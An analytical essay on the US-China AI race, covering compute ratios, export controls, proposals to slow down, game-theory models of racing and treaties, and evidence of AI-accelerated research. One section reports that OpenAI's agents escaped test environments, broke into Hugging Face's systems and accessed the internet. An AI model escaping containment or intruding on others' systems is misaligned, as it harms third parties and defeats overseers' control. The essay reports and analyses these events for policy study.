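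A failure of export controls would be more serious. If the United States had only four times as much compute as China, instead of nine times, and each lab kept the same share of its country's compute, a leading American lab would have 1.6 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. It would need 64 percent of its compute to match the Chinese lab's research. The American lab's advantage would disappear if the national ratio fell to about 2.6 to 1.

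Smuggling may already have reduced America's advantage in compute over China more than most estimates suggest. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports data showing that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be roughly 750,000 chips. If China has a tenth of the world's compute, it has around 1 million B300-equivalents. In the worst case, where all the smuggled chips were recent and the estimate of 1 million included none of them, the American advantage would fall from about 7 to 1 to about 4 to 1. The real effect is probably smaller, since many of the chips will be older and existing estimates include some smuggling.

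The arrival date matters here because the ratio of American to Chinese compute may fall even without smuggling. If the United States has an eightfold advantage at the end of 2026 and its compute doubles every year, the ratio would fall to 2.6 to 1 in autumn 2029 with Chinese compute tripling every year, or around the end of 2031 with Chinese compute growing 2.5-fold every year. Slowing down could therefore put the American lead at greater risk in the early 2030s than in 2027.

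Parrack expects extra chips to speed up research more as AI takes over the work. If so, this would help the United States as long as it had more chips than China, but hurt it if China ever had more.

### Could the United States recover a lost lead?

The United States could lose its lead by accident if it misjudged how far ahead it was. Estimates of the lead in late 2026 range from two or three months to nine. A government that thought it had an eight-month lead might expect to stay ahead for 16 months at half speed, but if the real lead were three months, China would catch up in six.

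Chinese labs could also overtake American ones without anyone in America noticing immediately. If a lab releases a major model every six months, outsiders may learn about its progress up to six months late. The United States, still at half speed, could fall three months behind in that time. If it then returned to full speed and its research were 1.9 times as fast as China's, it would catch up in a little over three months. It could also copy Chinese advances, as China has copied American ones.

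The AI Futures Project relies on the United States being able to speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Thiessen (2026) rejects this idea in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quoting Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, who compares AI with Cold War missiles. Brose argues that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by producing more of them. But a country with better AI can use it to build the next generation faster, so the country behind may never catch up. Anduril sells AI-driven weapons and has an interest in the United States not slowing down, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

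Whether Brose is right depends on how much a small lead speeds up research. With a 1.9-fold advantage from compute, the United States could recover as long as being ahead sped up Chinese research by a factor of less than 1.9. That seems safe to assume in 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, but this compares the company with its own past, when it had much weaker AI. A lab three months behind has AI almost as good as the leader's, so it should get most of the same speedup.

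A country that slows down may not be able to catch up during takeoff. If a few months of progress doubled the speed of research, and then doubled it again, the country in front could pull away before the other had restarted its training runs. A slowdown that continued into takeoff would need a larger safety margin than one in 2026, or much better information about what the rival was doing.

Anthropic gives a different reason for keeping a large lead. In its 2028 scenarios, a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It also warns that Chinese labs take fewer precautions, noting that only three of the top 13 had published any safety test results as of 2025. Slowing down would then achieve little if it put a less careful lab in the lead.

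A two-month lead would be gone after four months at half speed, which is hardly enough time for a serious research project. Anthropic thinks tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would let the United States work at half speed for two to four years before losing it. People who want to slow down therefore have a reason to support export controls, and Amodei's plan includes both a slowdown and export controls.

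### What safety rules cost

Most proposed safety laws require much less of companies than pacing would. According to Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law mainly require large AI companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

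He estimated the cost from the budgets of two organisations that already do such tests, METR at about $5 million a year and Apollo Research at about $15 million. A large company might spend $25 million. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1 percent to the training cost. Employees of AI labs told him the real cost, including staff time and delays, might be ten times higher, or 1 percent. He allowed another 1 percent for the next round of demands, such as independent audits and checks on where chips are.

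If the rules added 2 percent to the cost of training, a country that could have trained a model ten times as large as its rival's could still train one 9.8 times as large. By the square-root rule, 2 percent less compute would slow research by about 1 percent, or less than four days a year. Alexander conceded that there might be ten such rules, each adding 10 percent. That would double the cost of training and cut a tenfold advantage to fivefold, which could matter in a close race. IFP's estimates for Nvidia's B30A suggest that selling China advanced chips could shrink the lead even more.

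Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of this but not with the conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argued that the direct cost of compliance is a poor measure of how much it slows an organisation. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, and he thinks they slow the company by far more than 2.5 percent. Rules also tend to accumulate, and talented young researchers may prefer to work where there are fewer rules.

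Krishnan doesn't estimate the total effect, but if compliance slowed American labs by 10 percent and didn't affect Chinese ones, the lead would shrink by 1.2 months a year. That would hardly matter if advanced AI arrived in 2028. But an eight-month lead would be gone by the summer of 2033, so the same rules could change who led if advanced AI arrived in 2035. Alexander also expects stricter rules to become a greater risk in the 2030s, once China has solved its chip shortage.

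Some safety rules might even increase the American lead. SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle. Krishnan doubts that better security would help much, because labs already protect models worth billions of dollars and he sees little sign that theft drives Chinese progress. Both writers are more worried about rules on how people use AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their systems for discrimination every year. These assessments could slow adoption, where China is already strong.

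### What happened when OpenAI paused

In 2026 OpenAI, a leading AI company, stopped part of its work while its rivals continued. That summer, its AI agents escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Parrack, OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents.

On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI was pausing some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained in its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of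 the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

OpenAI fell to second place on Epoch AI's index in November, when its GPT-6 Astra scored five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a few days later, but that model also came second in Artificial Analysis's ranking.

The pauses, which lasted about 25 days in total, probably explain only a small part of this. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a company that made no progress for 25 days would fall about one point behind, and OpenAI stopped only some of its work in August. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have set OpenAI back further, but nobody outside the company knows whether that model would have beaten Claude Fable 5.2. The lead had also changed many times before without any pause.

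The United States did not lose ground to China during these months. Another American company took the record, and most estimates of the American lead rose in November, though new chip rules and measures against distillation may explain the rise. A country with several leading labs can keep its lead even if one of them stops. A company acting alone can make its own models safer, but it can't give the world much more time. This pause did little to slow AI as a whole because the other labs kept working.

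Parrack also argues that a steadier pace might have been just as fast overall for OpenAI, because failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed the company by weeks to months. A lab that slowed by 10 percent would lose about five weeks a year, while OpenAI's two pauses took three and a half weeks within two months. But it is uncertain whether slower research would have prevented the incidents. Better containment might have been enough, and OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

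### Why companies want to slow down together

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and researchers to its competitors, so company heads have mostly called for slowing down together. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made the proposal. A slowdown that kept every company in its present position would benefit the leading company. Karpf also objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

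Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic has begun to do. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, governments try to reach an agreement with China. He says pacing does not mean halting. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that by 7 December Amodei was willing to support a pause if it was part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. He still opposed an American delay that China didn't join.

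American competition law makes it difficult for companies to agree to slow down together. On 18 September, the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. An agreement to limit research could deprive customers of better products, and a court may not accept safety as a justification.

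Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request a ruse and think safety talks can go ahead without an exemption. A legal requirement to slow down would avoid much of the problem, because companies would be obeying the same rule instead of making a deal with each other. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already impose such a requirement with little preparation. Amodei's November essay proposes speed limits, set by legislation, to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. These limits would also apply to Anthropic's American competitors.

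## How do rivals act when they think time favours one side?

A country that expects to lose its lead in AI benefits if advanced AI arrives early, while a rival that expects to catch up benefits from delay. Governments partly control the arrival date, because they can speed AI up with money and chips or slow it down with limits on research. If China will be able to make enough good chips in the 2030s, Washington has a reason to want advanced AI early and Beijing has a reason to want it late. That makes a joint slowdown hard to agree on, unless both governments think a race would be very dangerous.

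### What a country gains by hurrying

The United States would gain little by bringing forward the arrival of advanced AI for everyone. MacAskill estimates that a year's delay around 2027 would lower the American chance of winning by only about one percentage point. If arriving a year earlier added more than about one point to the risk of a catastrophe in 2027, the United States would be worse off, even if it thought losing to China was as bad as the catastrophe.

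Governments act on what they expect, which may be wrong:

| | China expects to catch up | China expects to fall further behind |
|---|---|---|
| **US expects its lead to shrink** | The US hurries, China prefers delay | Both hurry |
| **US expects its lead to grow** | Both can accept delay | The US can wait, China hurries |

When both countries want the same thing in this table, at least one of them is wrong about the trend. Such mistakes are easy to make, and even the AI Futures Project underestimated America's compute advantage at the end of 2026. An American government that hurried because it expected China to overtake soon could have given up time unnecessarily.

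Rivals can also disagree about who is stronger today. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the example of Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain of winning a war, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50 percent. Japan had better intelligence about both armies but couldn't use it to persuade Russia. The Russians would not have believed a boast, and revealing the war plan would have made it less likely to work. AI labs have similar reasons to hide what their unreleased models can do.

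### Why a rising country can't promise restraint

Two countries can fail to reach a bargain even if they agree about who is stronger. War harms both sides, so there is always some peaceful settlement that both would prefer. But if one country is becoming stronger, it will later be able to demand better terms, and no court can hold it to its earlier promises. Fearon shows that the declining country may therefore fight while its chances are still good. It may do so even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it wants to avoid the peace it would have to accept later.

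German leaders worried in 1914 that Russia would grow stronger. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone knew that a stronger Russia would have pushed harder there. Fearon thinks that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but didn't cause the war by itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict and derived a simple test. Suppose that fighting destroys a share d of what the two sides are dividing, and that the declining side's chance of winning is about to fall by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, bargaining fails when

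Δ × (1 − d) > d

The left side is what the declining country gains by fighting now instead of later. The right side is what the two countries together save by not fighting.

### A treaty that both sides want and neither can keep

The test also works for AI if we replace the war with an all-out race. Suppose the winner gets all the benefits of advanced AI, but accidents and waste from racing destroy 10 percent of their value. Suppose also that the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning a race today. A treaty that slowed both countries for several years would give China time to build chip factories, and the American chance would fall to 50 percent.

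If the United States races now, it can expect 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of the full value, and China can expect 18 percent. A treaty that split the benefits 75 to 25 would be better for both. But after the slowdown, China could expect 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 percent from a race, so it would no longer accept 25. The United States could then count on at most 55 percent, so it would do better to refuse the treaty and race now.

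| Value destroyed by a race | US share from racing now | Most the US can count on after the slowdown | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 72 percent | 55 percent | Fails |
| 20 percent | 64 percent | 60 percent | Fails |
| 30 percent | 56 percent | 65 percent | Can hold |

In this example, a treaty becomes possible once a race would destroy more than about 23 percent of the value. Evidence that racing is dangerous therefore makes a treaty easier to reach, if both governments believe it. A slower shift in power would also help, because the United States would keep good terms for longer.

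The United States could instead be the rising side for the next few years if export controls keep widening its lead in compute. Beijing would then have to judge whether Washington would keep its promises once it was further ahead.

Debs and Monteiro argue that countries may start preventive wars because they can't tell whether a rival is really arming, according to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* in Political Violence at a Glance. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, over a nuclear programme that didn't exist. A secret AI project would be even harder to rule out than a nuclear one, since much of AI progress consists of ideas.

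A war between the United States and China over AI research still seems unlikely. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that both countries have nuclear weapons and that many policymakers would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think either country might risk war if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

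### How a race makes AI less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that give up safety for speed. Each team has skill c and chooses a safety level s, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Safety costs speed, so the team with the highest c − s wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

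If every team knows the others' skill, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by a margin m. The second team can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − m. This is worthwhile if s − m is greater than (1 − e) × s, which is what the team gets by letting the leader win. To stay in front, the leader can therefore choose no more safety than

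s = m / e

With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster.

The results are different if the teams know nobody's skill, including their own. If skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0 percent | 42 percent |
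| Two teams, e = 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80 percent | 83 percent |

Disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other, and when they know more about each other's progress. A team that sees a close rival knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. A team that doesn't know where its rivals stand might be far ahead or far behind, so the same cut is less likely to matter.

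The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes one race with one winner, in which each team chooses its safety level only once and knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Real labs might underestimate the risk. They might also be more careful than the model's teams, since they can lose customers if their product is unsafe. The model is most useful for showing why a large lead can make the leader safer, which supports Anthropic's case for export controls.

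The model also shows why close rivals find it hard to do what would be best for both. LawAI, which studies AI law, argues that the United States and China should race less if they are neck and neck, but in the model that is when each is most tempted to cut corners.

### The case for racing

One of the few numerical arguments for an American race comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. It gives extinction a value of 0 and a future in which a multinational project builds AI a value of 1. These are its average assumptions:

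| Who builds advanced AI | Chance of extinction | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US, after a race | 10 percent | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China, after a race | 20 percent | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, after the US drops out | 15 percent | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| A multinational project | 2 percent | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Racing has an average value of 0.75, slightly more than the 0.72 from dropping out. Working towards a multinational project is better than racing if the effort has a 20 percent chance of success, but not if it has only a 10 percent chance.

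The simulation draws the two countries' arrival dates independently, so the United States wins only a little over half of the races despite starting a year ahead. If it won 95 percent, as MacAskill estimates for 2027, racing would be worth 0.84, and a multinational project would need a 47 percent chance of success to be the better choice.

But the result depends just as much on how dangerous a race is. With a 95 percent chance of an American win, dropping out becomes better than racing if the risk of extinction after that win is 24 percent instead of 10. The simulation's author chose the inputs to represent a typical reader, but personally puts the risk from AI at about 60 percent overall and 45 percent without a race, which would make dropping out the better choice.

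### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is not in any country's own interest. They begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, which form a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers show only which outcomes a country prefers:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 2 |

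Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, although both would be better off if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the value of both countries racing from 2 to 1, because a race would make war more likely and leave less time for safety research and new laws. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not let a country dominate others, and a rival could steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

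They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. On their new numbers, however, racing is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Their argument therefore also requires that a country's restraint make its rival less likely to race. If American racing made China certain to race, racing would be worth 1 to the United States. Holding back would be worth more than that if it made China more than one-third likely to hold back too. With the original payoffs, that probability would have to be above two-thirds.

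The second change is open to dispute. *China won't win the AI race*, an essay on LessWrong, observes that gradual economic and military gains can look like a stronger reason to race, even without a decisive advantage. A country that can't win outright may still want to be richer and better armed than its rival.

Arbel and Tokson add in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that racing also speeds up the rival, because competitors copy what works, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models. Rendall and colleagues emphasise the danger that humans lose control of AI altogether, in which case neither country wins.

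Supporters and opponents of racing disagree about the danger and about how much the winner would gain, but they disagree most about whether China would race regardless of what the United States did. The simulation assumes that China would build advanced AI about four years later if the United States dropped out. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, notes that supporters of racing often take it for granted that China would race anyway, and warns that an American crash programme could start a race with China.

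### Does Beijing think it is in a race?

Public evidence suggests that Beijing is not racing to build AGI, though it could be doing so in secret. In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025) found little sign that the Chinese state considers an AGI breakthrough an urgent threat, which fits its focus on AI adoption. Chinese technologists who think AGI is near have a reason not to say so, because the Communist Party worries that AGI could create rival centres of power.

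China also doesn't look much like a country in a race. Rendall and colleagues see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and Chinese labs publish many of their best models. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, notes that Beijing made companies seek approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chips even after Washington had allowed sales. A government determined to reach AGI first would probably have taken every good chip it could get.

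American officials talk about a race much more openly than Chinese officials do. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President Vance's warning that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." But the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either. It agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 AI chips to China.

The evidence about Beijing fits two different beliefs. A government would focus on adoption and on making its own chips if it thought AGI was far away, but also if it expected AGI and thought time was on its side. A government that thought AGI was far away might start racing after an American breakthrough, while one that thought time was on its side might welcome a slowdown now but refuse to extend it once China had caught up. Most of this evidence predates the November 2026 rule on rented chips, which gives Beijing a new reason to doubt that it can safely wait.

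### What would make a joint slowdown acceptable?

What a treaty needs to include depends on what the two governments want. Graylin thinks their commercial competition resembles a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. If so, talking might be enough, and Fearon doubts that two countries would have trouble coordinating if that were their only problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating, so the governments would also need ways to detect and punish cheating.

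Inspectors could count chips and check what large data centres were doing more easily than they could monitor new ideas. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, rivals that know exactly how close they are to each other may take more risks. Inspections would therefore be safest if they showed whether each side was keeping to agreed limits but revealed little about how good its AI models were.

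Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest punishing countries that cheat with severe economic sanctions, but concede that few concrete proposals are strong enough to stop a major power. In the original prisoner's dilemma, cheating on a rival that holds back raises a country's payoff from 3 to 4, so the penalty would have to be worth more than 1 to deter cheating.

Inspections and sanctions wouldn't solve the commitment problem if the treaty let one side catch up. Fearon's remedy is for the rising side to limit its new strength. If China agreed to expand its compute no faster than the United States, the present ratio of their compute would last and the United States would have less reason to race first.

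China would want something in return for staying behind. Advanced chips would be risky to offer, because they would increase China's power to demand more later. Powell's analysis suggests that small deliveries are less dangerous than one large transfer that suddenly changes the balance of power. The United States could also offer a share of the income from AI, or access to American models, which it could withdraw if China broke the agreement.

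The United States might accept a less favourable ratio if it could return to full speed quickly. Data centres that kept serving customers during a slowdown would still be available for research if the treaty collapsed. China would need assurance that Washington wouldn't use the slowdown to tighten export controls and then restart with a larger lead.

Any such treaty would probably have to be temporary or change over time. As software improves, developers will need fewer chips to build the same AI, and inspecting large data centres will reveal less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see the same weakness in a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang for countries to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. They think this could give countries more time, but that a mistaken attack on a data centre could lead to nuclear war.

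Sharing safety research would be easier than agreeing to slow down, because neither country wants the other to lose control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues compare it to the United States telling the Soviet Union, during the Cold War, about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing research requires little trust, and either country could begin before the other had agreed to a slowdown.

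## Would an early lead last?

A lead of a few months in AI would probably become permanent only if AI made research much faster and the leader could keep the results from its rivals long enough to turn them into wealth or military power. Otherwise, the follower would reach the same capabilities a few months later and face a stronger competitor that it could still beat.

### What a decisive strategic advantage is

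In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a decisive strategic advantage as a superiority in technology and other areas sufficient to enable the leading actor to achieve "complete world domination". A country with the best models, or even the largest economy, does not have such an advantage if others can still resist it. A country could also have the advantage and choose not to use it.

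A lead of months could become a lasting one if AI took over enough of the leader's research to speed it up while the follower still relied mainly on people. The gap between their models would widen, and the leader could then use its better AI to outgrow the follower's economy or build weapons the follower couldn't match.

Each step can fail. Research may not speed up much, because experiments need chips and the easy ideas run out. The gap may close if the follower steals the leader's models or the leader pauses. Better AI may not bring dominance if factories take years to build or the follower has nuclear weapons.

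### A six-month lead at ten times the speed

Suppose two labs are six months apart and improve their models at the normal speed. The leader's AI then becomes good enough to make the lab's progress ten times as fast. By the time the follower reaches the same point six months later, the leader has made 60 months' worth of progress at the normal speed.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's progress since then | Follower's position | Gap in months of ordinary progress |
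|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 months short of the speed-up | 6 |
| 3 | 30 | 3 months short | 33 |
| 6 | 60 | Speeds up too | 60 |
| 12 | 120 | 60 | 60 |

In general, once both labs have sped up,

gap in ordinary progress = delay × speed

Five years of ordinary progress is a lot, roughly the difference between the best models of December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and those of December 2026.

However, the follower never falls more than six months behind in time. If progress reached a limit after 120 months' worth of improvements, the leader would reach it in one year and the follower in a year and a half. The leader would have to use its advantage before the follower caught up. If research kept getting faster, the gap would grow beyond 60 months' worth of improvements.

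### How theft, copying or open release would close the gap

If the follower stole the leader's newest model and methods in the sixth month, the 60-month gap would vanish, but the leader would still have more chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab's extra compute makes its research 1.9 times as fast. This suggests that, with equally good AI, the American lab would be ahead by about 28 months of ordinary progress after another half year.

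Open release would limit the gap in a similar way. A leader that published every model one month after finishing it could never be much more than ten months of ordinary progress ahead, as long as the follower had enough chips to use the models.

Slower kinds of copying would help the follower much less than they do now if AI made research much faster. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that people would still leak secrets, spy and adopt technology at a human pace. DeepSeek took four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning models. If research moved at ten times the normal speed, a four-month delay would equal 40 months of progress at the normal speed.

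A leader could also stop selling its best models, which would prevent rivals from distilling them. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. If progress were ten times faster, six weeks of secrecy would hide about 14 months of ordinary progress. The commenter also expected a lab further into takeoff to be much harder to hack. That may be true of attacks over the internet, but an employee with access to the model could still leak it.

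### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, studying internal data and holding about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled on well-specified tasks, meaning those that software or a language model can grade.

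The evidence METR could publish relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

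Unreleased models make a difference too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors had more influence in late 2025. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and credited reasoning models, so some of the faster progress may come from one good idea that people had in 2024.

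### Is progress compounding?

METR's estimate compares average speeds before and after October 2025, so it doesn't show that progress is compounding. A single jump to a new, constant speed would give the same result as the start of a continuing acceleration. After a single jump, Anthropic would still be working at twice its old pace in late 2027. If the pace doubled every year, it would be working at four times that pace.

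*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that METR looked for obstacles that would prevent further acceleration and found none. But Anthropic redacted the details. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

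Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

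Better software in turn requires researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of the gain in software, or four- to ninefold. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

Under the same formulas, the tenfold progress in the example is still far away. Cotra's figures imply that software provides between half and two thirds of all progress. For total progress to go ten times as fast, software would have to improve 15 to 19 times as fast, and researchers would have to work 210 to 360 times as fast, even if new ideas did not get harder to find. Extra chips would reduce these numbers.

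By Cotra's argument, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice its old pace, because ideas get harder to find. If Anthropic kept up the doubled pace through 2027 without faster growth in compute, that would be a sign that AI's contribution was still growing.

OpenAI seems to have sped up as well. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text from the company's own code. Their prediction error, measured as log-perplexity, has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 until then. This makes it less likely that Anthropic is pulling away, though it doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are gaining useful abilities seven times as fast. Neither study covers Chinese labs, so they provide little evidence about whether the American lead over China is compounding.

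### Could the leader outgrow everyone else?

A country with much better AI might come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, considers whether one country could end up with more than 99 percent of world output. This could happen if growth became superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself kept rising. If the follower's economy takes the same path some time later, the leader's economy is larger by a factor of

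2^(delay / doubling time)

During a six-month delay, an economy grows by a factor of 1.01 if it doubles every 24 years, as it does at 3 percent annual growth. It grows by a factor of 1.4 if it doubles every year and 64 if it doubles every month.

Reaching 99 percent would take even faster growth. A country that began with a quarter of world output, about the present American share, would need a little over eight more doublings than everyone else. A six-month delay would allow that many only if its economy doubled about every three weeks. With a four-year delay, doubling about every six months would be enough. Since a chip factory now takes years to build, a lead of a few months seems too short for economic dominance unless the delay grows during takeoff or the leader blocks the follower's growth.

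Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, simulated how such a delay might grow. The model follows the gap between two economies in AI quality, in how widely they use AI, and in hardware. The leader gets a head start of three to 24 months. Leaving aside the other feedbacks, the gap in AI quality then changes in proportion to

e^(λt)

where t is time in years. If λ is −0.15, copying wins and the gap halves every 4.6 years. If λ is 0.5, AI research reinforces itself and the gap doubles every 1.4 years.

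With a six-month head start, the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years in about half of the simulations. Research reinforced itself in 96 percent of all cases with a gap this large, and these cases took about ten years on average to reach it.

The simulations can't give the probability of dominance, because the results depend on the range of λ that Sytsma chose. Sytsma spread the values evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so λ is positive in about five eighths of the simulations. In this model, a positive λ always makes the gap grow eventually. Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace all human labour and that its owners never lose control of it.

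In the simulations, lengthening the head start from three months to 24 hardly changed how often the economies converged, which stayed near 20 percent. When investment responded quickly, the longer head start raised the share of simulations with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent. Whether a lead lasted therefore depended more on how AI research worked than on the lead's initial length.

Sytsma also tested countermeasures, such as restricting the leader's access to chips, that began once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest package prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases where research did not reinforce itself, but in only 12 percent of cases where it did. A follower facing a fast takeoff would therefore have to act before the leader was that far ahead.

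### Could it dominate by force?

Military dominance could come sooner than economic dominance, but a nuclear-armed rival is hard to defeat because the leader would have to destroy or intercept almost all of the rival's warheads, including those on submarines. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI, interviewed senior national security leaders and found enough uncertainty about the technology to allow incompatible visions of future security.

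A follower might keep some bargaining power even if its superintelligence is weaker than the leader's. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the United States has the stronger superintelligence but makes a deal with China's, offering it resources in distant space in exchange for its cooperation.

The leader may also be a company, which has no army. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop where forecasters and policy experts estimated who would build the first AI that makes AI research ten times as fast. On average, they gave a government-led project a 34 percent chance, assuming the AI is built in the United States by 2035. A private leader would need the government's help, or at least its permission, to turn its AI into military power, and negotiating over that would use up part of a short lead.

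### What earlier technological leads suggest

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The CIA had thought 1953 was the most likely date. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. The theft probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but its engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors. Likewise, a country that stole an AI model would still need chips to run it.

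The monopoly did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union either. The United States had only 13 bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, the year Stalin blockaded West Berlin. American leaders were also unwilling to start a war to keep the monopoly. The comparison is imperfect because AI can help design better AI, while an atomic bomb couldn't help design a better bomb.

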